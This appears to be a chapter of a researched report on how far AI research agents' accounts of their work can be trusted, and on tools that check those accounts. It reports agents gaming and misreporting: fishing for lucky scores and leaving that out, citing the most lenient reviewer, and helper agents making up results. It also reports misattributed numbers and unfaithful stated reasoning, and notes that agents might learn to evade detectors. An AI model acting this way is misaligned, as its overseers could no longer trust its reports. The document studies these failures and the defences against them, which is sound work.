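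GPT-5.6 Sol left out its repeated runs in one study but reported a failure in the other. The tasks may explain the difference. Epoch AI asked for a method that scored higher than a known one, so an agent without a good idea could still gain from lucky runs. Kirgis and colleagues asked for a research paper, which can present a negative result. A bank that asks an agent for the highest AUC sets a task more like Epoch AI's. This explanation is tentative because it rests on only a few runs.

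Honest reports can still be hard to use. One expert who reviewed the agents' papers found so many qualifications in the prose that it was often hard to tell what the agent had done. The agents also had access to several automatic reviewers. In their final reports, they cited the most lenient reviewer's recommendation to accept early drafts, although the others were much less favourable.

Long projects add another source of error, because an agent often passes parts of the work to other agents and relies on their reports. Kirgis and colleagues found five cases in which a helper agent misreported or made up results. The main agent caught all five, but it had explicit instructions to check its helpers' work.

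None of these studies compared agents' reports with people's reports on similar work. People make such mistakes too. Alfaqeeh and colleagues cite a 2016 study in which a program recalculated the statistics reported in psychology papers and found at least one inconsistency in about half of the papers. The program checked whether the numbers agreed with one another, but not whether they came from the right experiment, so its result can't show whether people or agents report more accurately.

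### Checking a report against the records

Defenders of agents can reply that false reports matter less if someone can check them. An agent leaves code, result files and a transcript of its commands, while an analyst who tunes a model by hand may leave almost nothing. Every error described so far was found through such records or by users who tried the work themselves.

But checking by hand is slow. In *AI agents can't yet do open-ended AI research*, an essay about the study by Kirgis and colleagues, two other members of the team write that it spent over a hundred hours analysing the agents' logs. A bank that spent that long on every model would lose much of the time it saved through automation.

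Alfaqeeh and colleagues built a program that does part of this work. It takes each number with a decimal point, percent sign or exponent from the agent's paper, along with the words around it. It then looks for the same number, allowing for rounding, in the files the agent's experiments produced. It ignores the agent's prose and code, since a number that appears only there may not have come from an experiment.

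Finding the number is not enough, because a misattributed number is also in the files. The program therefore compares the words around the number in the paper with the labels attached to it in the file:

$$s = \frac{|C \cap E|}{\sqrt{|C \cup E|}\,\sqrt{|C|}}$$

Here $C$ is the set of words around the number in the paper, $E$ is the set of words in the file's label, $|C \cap E|$ is the number of words they share, and $|C \cup E|$ is the number of different words across both sets. If the bank's report gives the "German XGBoost test AUC" as 0.803 and the file labels 0.803 "XGBoost test AUC", the two share three words out of four, and the score is 3/(2 × 2) = 0.75.

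The program then repeats the search with up to ten nearby numbers that the agent did not report, such as 0.801 and 0.805. It certifies the claim only if the score is at least 0.12 and higher than the score of every nearby number. This guards against coincidences in files with many similar results.

People judged that 78 of the 85 claims the program certified (92%) came from the right result. But the program certified only about 23% of all claims. Most of the claims it did not certify were also correct, so a missing certificate is a reason to look more closely but isn't evidence of an error.

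The table compares the program with two other methods on 129 numbers that were not used to tune any of the three. Of these numbers, 94 were supported and 35 were not.

| Method | Supported numbers accepted (of 94) | Unsupported numbers accepted (of 35) |
|---|---|---|
| Accept any number that appears in the files | 94 | 33 |
| Ask a language model, given the best matches | 91 | 11 |
| Claim checker | 51 | 6 |
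| Accept only if the checker and the language model agree | 51 | 1 |

Searching for the number alone accepts nearly everything. The language model accepts far more of the correct claims than the checker does, but also more of the wrong ones. Requiring both to agree works best for a bank that wants to rely on a number without further checks, though someone would still have to look at the 43 correct numbers that they don't both accept.

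The checker can still miss a mix-up between models with similar labels. Suppose the paper attributes 0.803 to XGBoost, but that number was the random forest's result, labeled "random forest test AUC", and XGBoost scored 0.791. The paper's words and the label share two words out of six, which gives a match score of about 0.41, well above the minimum of 0.12. The checker considers nearby numbers only down to 0.793, so it never compares the claim with XGBoost's true score. If no other nearby number has a better label, it certifies the wrong claim. AutoML leaderboards contain many similar labels and close scores, so a bank should raise the minimum or have the agent cite the exact run for each number.

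An experiment can also be flawed even when the report cites the correct source for its result. If the agent let information from the test loans into the training data, the AUC would be inflated, but the checker would still certify it because it matches the recorded result.

Checking every number can reveal more than checking only the most prominent ones. The official judge rated Anthropic's opus-5.5 almost as highly as OpenAI's sol-5.6, but the checker certified 14% of opus-5.5's numbers and 63% of sol-5.6's. Alfaqeeh and colleagues suggest that the judge examined only a few main results, which opus-5.5 usually reported correctly, but they didn't label enough of opus-5.5's claims to confirm this.

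Many important claims, such as "all changes are in place", contain no number. Yang and colleagues built FaithDetector to check these claims. It gives the language model GPT-6 Astra the agent's full report, the record of the work that preceded it, and instructions based on the kinds of error the researchers had found. The model picks out claims, compares each with the record, and gives its verdict with the evidence. For comparison, the researchers gave the same model the same report and record and simply asked it to find unfaithful claims.

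FaithDetector scored 93.06% on macro-F1, which averages performance on faithful and unfaithful claims, while the simple request scored 80.42%. The published rates imply that FaithDetector found about 421 of the 484 unfaithful claims and raised 42 false alarms, while the simple request found about 289 and raised 78. In one case, an agent had promised a list that loads more entries as the user scrolls, but its code used a button. Only FaithDetector detected the difference.

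FaithDetector raised one false alarm by being too strict. An agent reported that installing some software had created a certain file, which such an installation normally does, but the detector flagged the claim because the agent had not looked at the file afterwards. Yang and colleagues warn that their labels and the detector may share mistakes, and that training agents to satisfy an imperfect detector might teach them to evade it.

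Designers can also prevent some of these errors. Alfaqeeh and colleagues expect most misattribution would disappear if software inserted numbers into reports directly from result files. Woo and colleagues built an agent, YouRA, that keeps a permanent record of its hypotheses, failed attempts and the files behind each result. A separate check looks for made-up data after each run, and another compares the finished paper with the record. With all three language models they tried, automatic judges gave YouRA's papers higher average scores than those of two earlier systems. But the scores mostly reflect paper quality, so they don't show how many claims matched the evidence.

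### Testing an explanation of why the result works

A reader can confirm from the log that the AUC rose from 0.78 to 0.80 after the agent added the monthly burden, but not that the burden caused the rise, because the agent might have changed the tree depth at the same time. Agents often fail to make this distinction. In 25 of the 339 disputed claims that Yang and colleagues analysed, the agent stated a cause it had not established. In the silent audio case, a helper agent had suggested that one component might be to blame, and the main agent reported this as fact.

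An agent in the study by Kirgis and colleagues also generalized too far. It tried a few ways of using a model's internal signals to detect a change in the data, and when none worked, it concluded that no such signal could work. One expert reviewer called this "a huge leap". An agent can report individual test results accurately and still draw an unjustified general conclusion from them.

The usual way to test such an explanation is an ablation, which removes one part and measures what changes, as EVOSA does with the steps of a pipeline. *EvoCast* (Xu, Yan and colleagues, 2026) presents an agent system that runs ablations before it tries to improve a forecasting model. The system holds the data, the error measure and the budget constant, and picks the existing model with the lowest error. It then removes one part of that model at a time. If the error clearly rises, the part is useful, and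 if it falls, the part may be redundant or unsuitable for the task. The system draws no conclusion about the part if the error barely changes or the altered program crashes.

EvoCast also separates proposing changes from judging them. Language models suggest the changes and write the code, while ordinary programs run the tests and decide whether a new model replaces the old one. If a change helps in one run but not consistently across several random starts, it counts as "unstable" and the old model stays. This rule would have blocked the lucky runs in Epoch AI's test. A language model then writes the report using only the recorded results, including those of failed attempts. It could misread these results but can't change them.

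These ablations test an explanation of the starting model, not the agent's account of its own choices. They also show only that a part matters, not why. If the bank's agent removed the monthly burden and the AUC fell back to 0.78, the burden would clearly help, but the bank would need another test to show that it captures what borrowers can afford. If it does, the burden should probably matter more for borrowers with low incomes than for those with high incomes, and the bank could check this on loans the agent had not used.

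Like EVOSA's test, an ablation can miss a part if another part does the same job. An agent that chooses which parts to test may also skip the part whose removal would disprove its explanation. Anyone reviewing the agent's report should therefore ask which ablations it ran and which other explanations those ablations ruled out.

### The agent's account of its own reasoning

An agent's reasons for its own choices are the hardest to check. Many language models write out steps of reasoning before they answer. This text is not the calculation that produces the answer, though it looks like a record of how the model decided. Alfaqeeh and colleagues cite two studies from 2023 as evidence that a model's stated reasoning need not reflect the process behind its answer, even when the model has no incentive to deceive.

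Suppose the bank's agent chooses boosted trees mainly because that method appears often in the code it learned from. It could still justify the choice by writing that risk depends on combinations of inputs, because people commonly give that reason. The explanation would sound equally convincing whether or not that reason affected the choice.

The final report can also differ from the reasoning text. In Epoch AI's test, both agents' transcripts contained remarks that repeating the runs would falsely inflate the scores. Fable 5's transcript described the purpose of the runs as "purely to fish for better checkpoints" (saved versions of the model that happened to score well). The reports left this out or barely mentioned it. The transcripts also showed that the methods came from earlier work, which the reports hardly acknowledged. A bank can therefore learn things from the transcript that the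 report omits, even though the transcript may not fully record what led to a choice.

An agent can also give a wrong account of its work because it lacks the relevant information. In Li's crash-detection project, the agents worked from configuration files that described networks the code never built. Any explanation based on those files would have been false, however honest the agent was. When agents write the description that a model prints of itself, as in the experiments by Singh and colleagues, the description can leave out part of the model.

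The bank can test a stated reason by changing something that should not matter. It could run the agent 20 times with boosted trees first on the list of permitted algorithms and 20 times with them last. If the agent chose boosted trees 15 times when they were first and 5 times when they were last, and gave the same reason every time, the order of the list must have affected the choice without appearing in the explanation. This test can expose an influence the agent left out, but it can't identify all of them, and running a long project 40 times is expensive.

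Researchers can test self-reports more directly if they know the true reason for a model's choices. They could train a language model on loan decisions in which the loan's amount counts twice as much as its length, without stating this rule, and then ask the model how much weight it gives each. A correct answer would show that the model can report a rule it learned from examples. It would be weaker evidence that an agent can correctly report why it chose one pipeline after days of work, because nobody knows the true reasons in that case.

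For many purposes, the head of credit doesn't need to know what caused the agent's choice. If the agent justifies boosted trees on the grounds that combinations of inputs matter, the bank can compare deep trees with single-split ones, which can't combine inputs. If the deep trees do clearly better, the justification is probably sound, even if the agent chose boosted trees out of habit. The justification fails if the deep trees do no better, even if it accurately describes the agent's reasoning.

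The cause of an agent's choice matters more when it could have affected the evidence for that choice. An agent that repeats runs to find a lucky score changes the numbers the bank would use to judge its choice. The bank can protect itself by testing the final model once on loans the agent has never seen.
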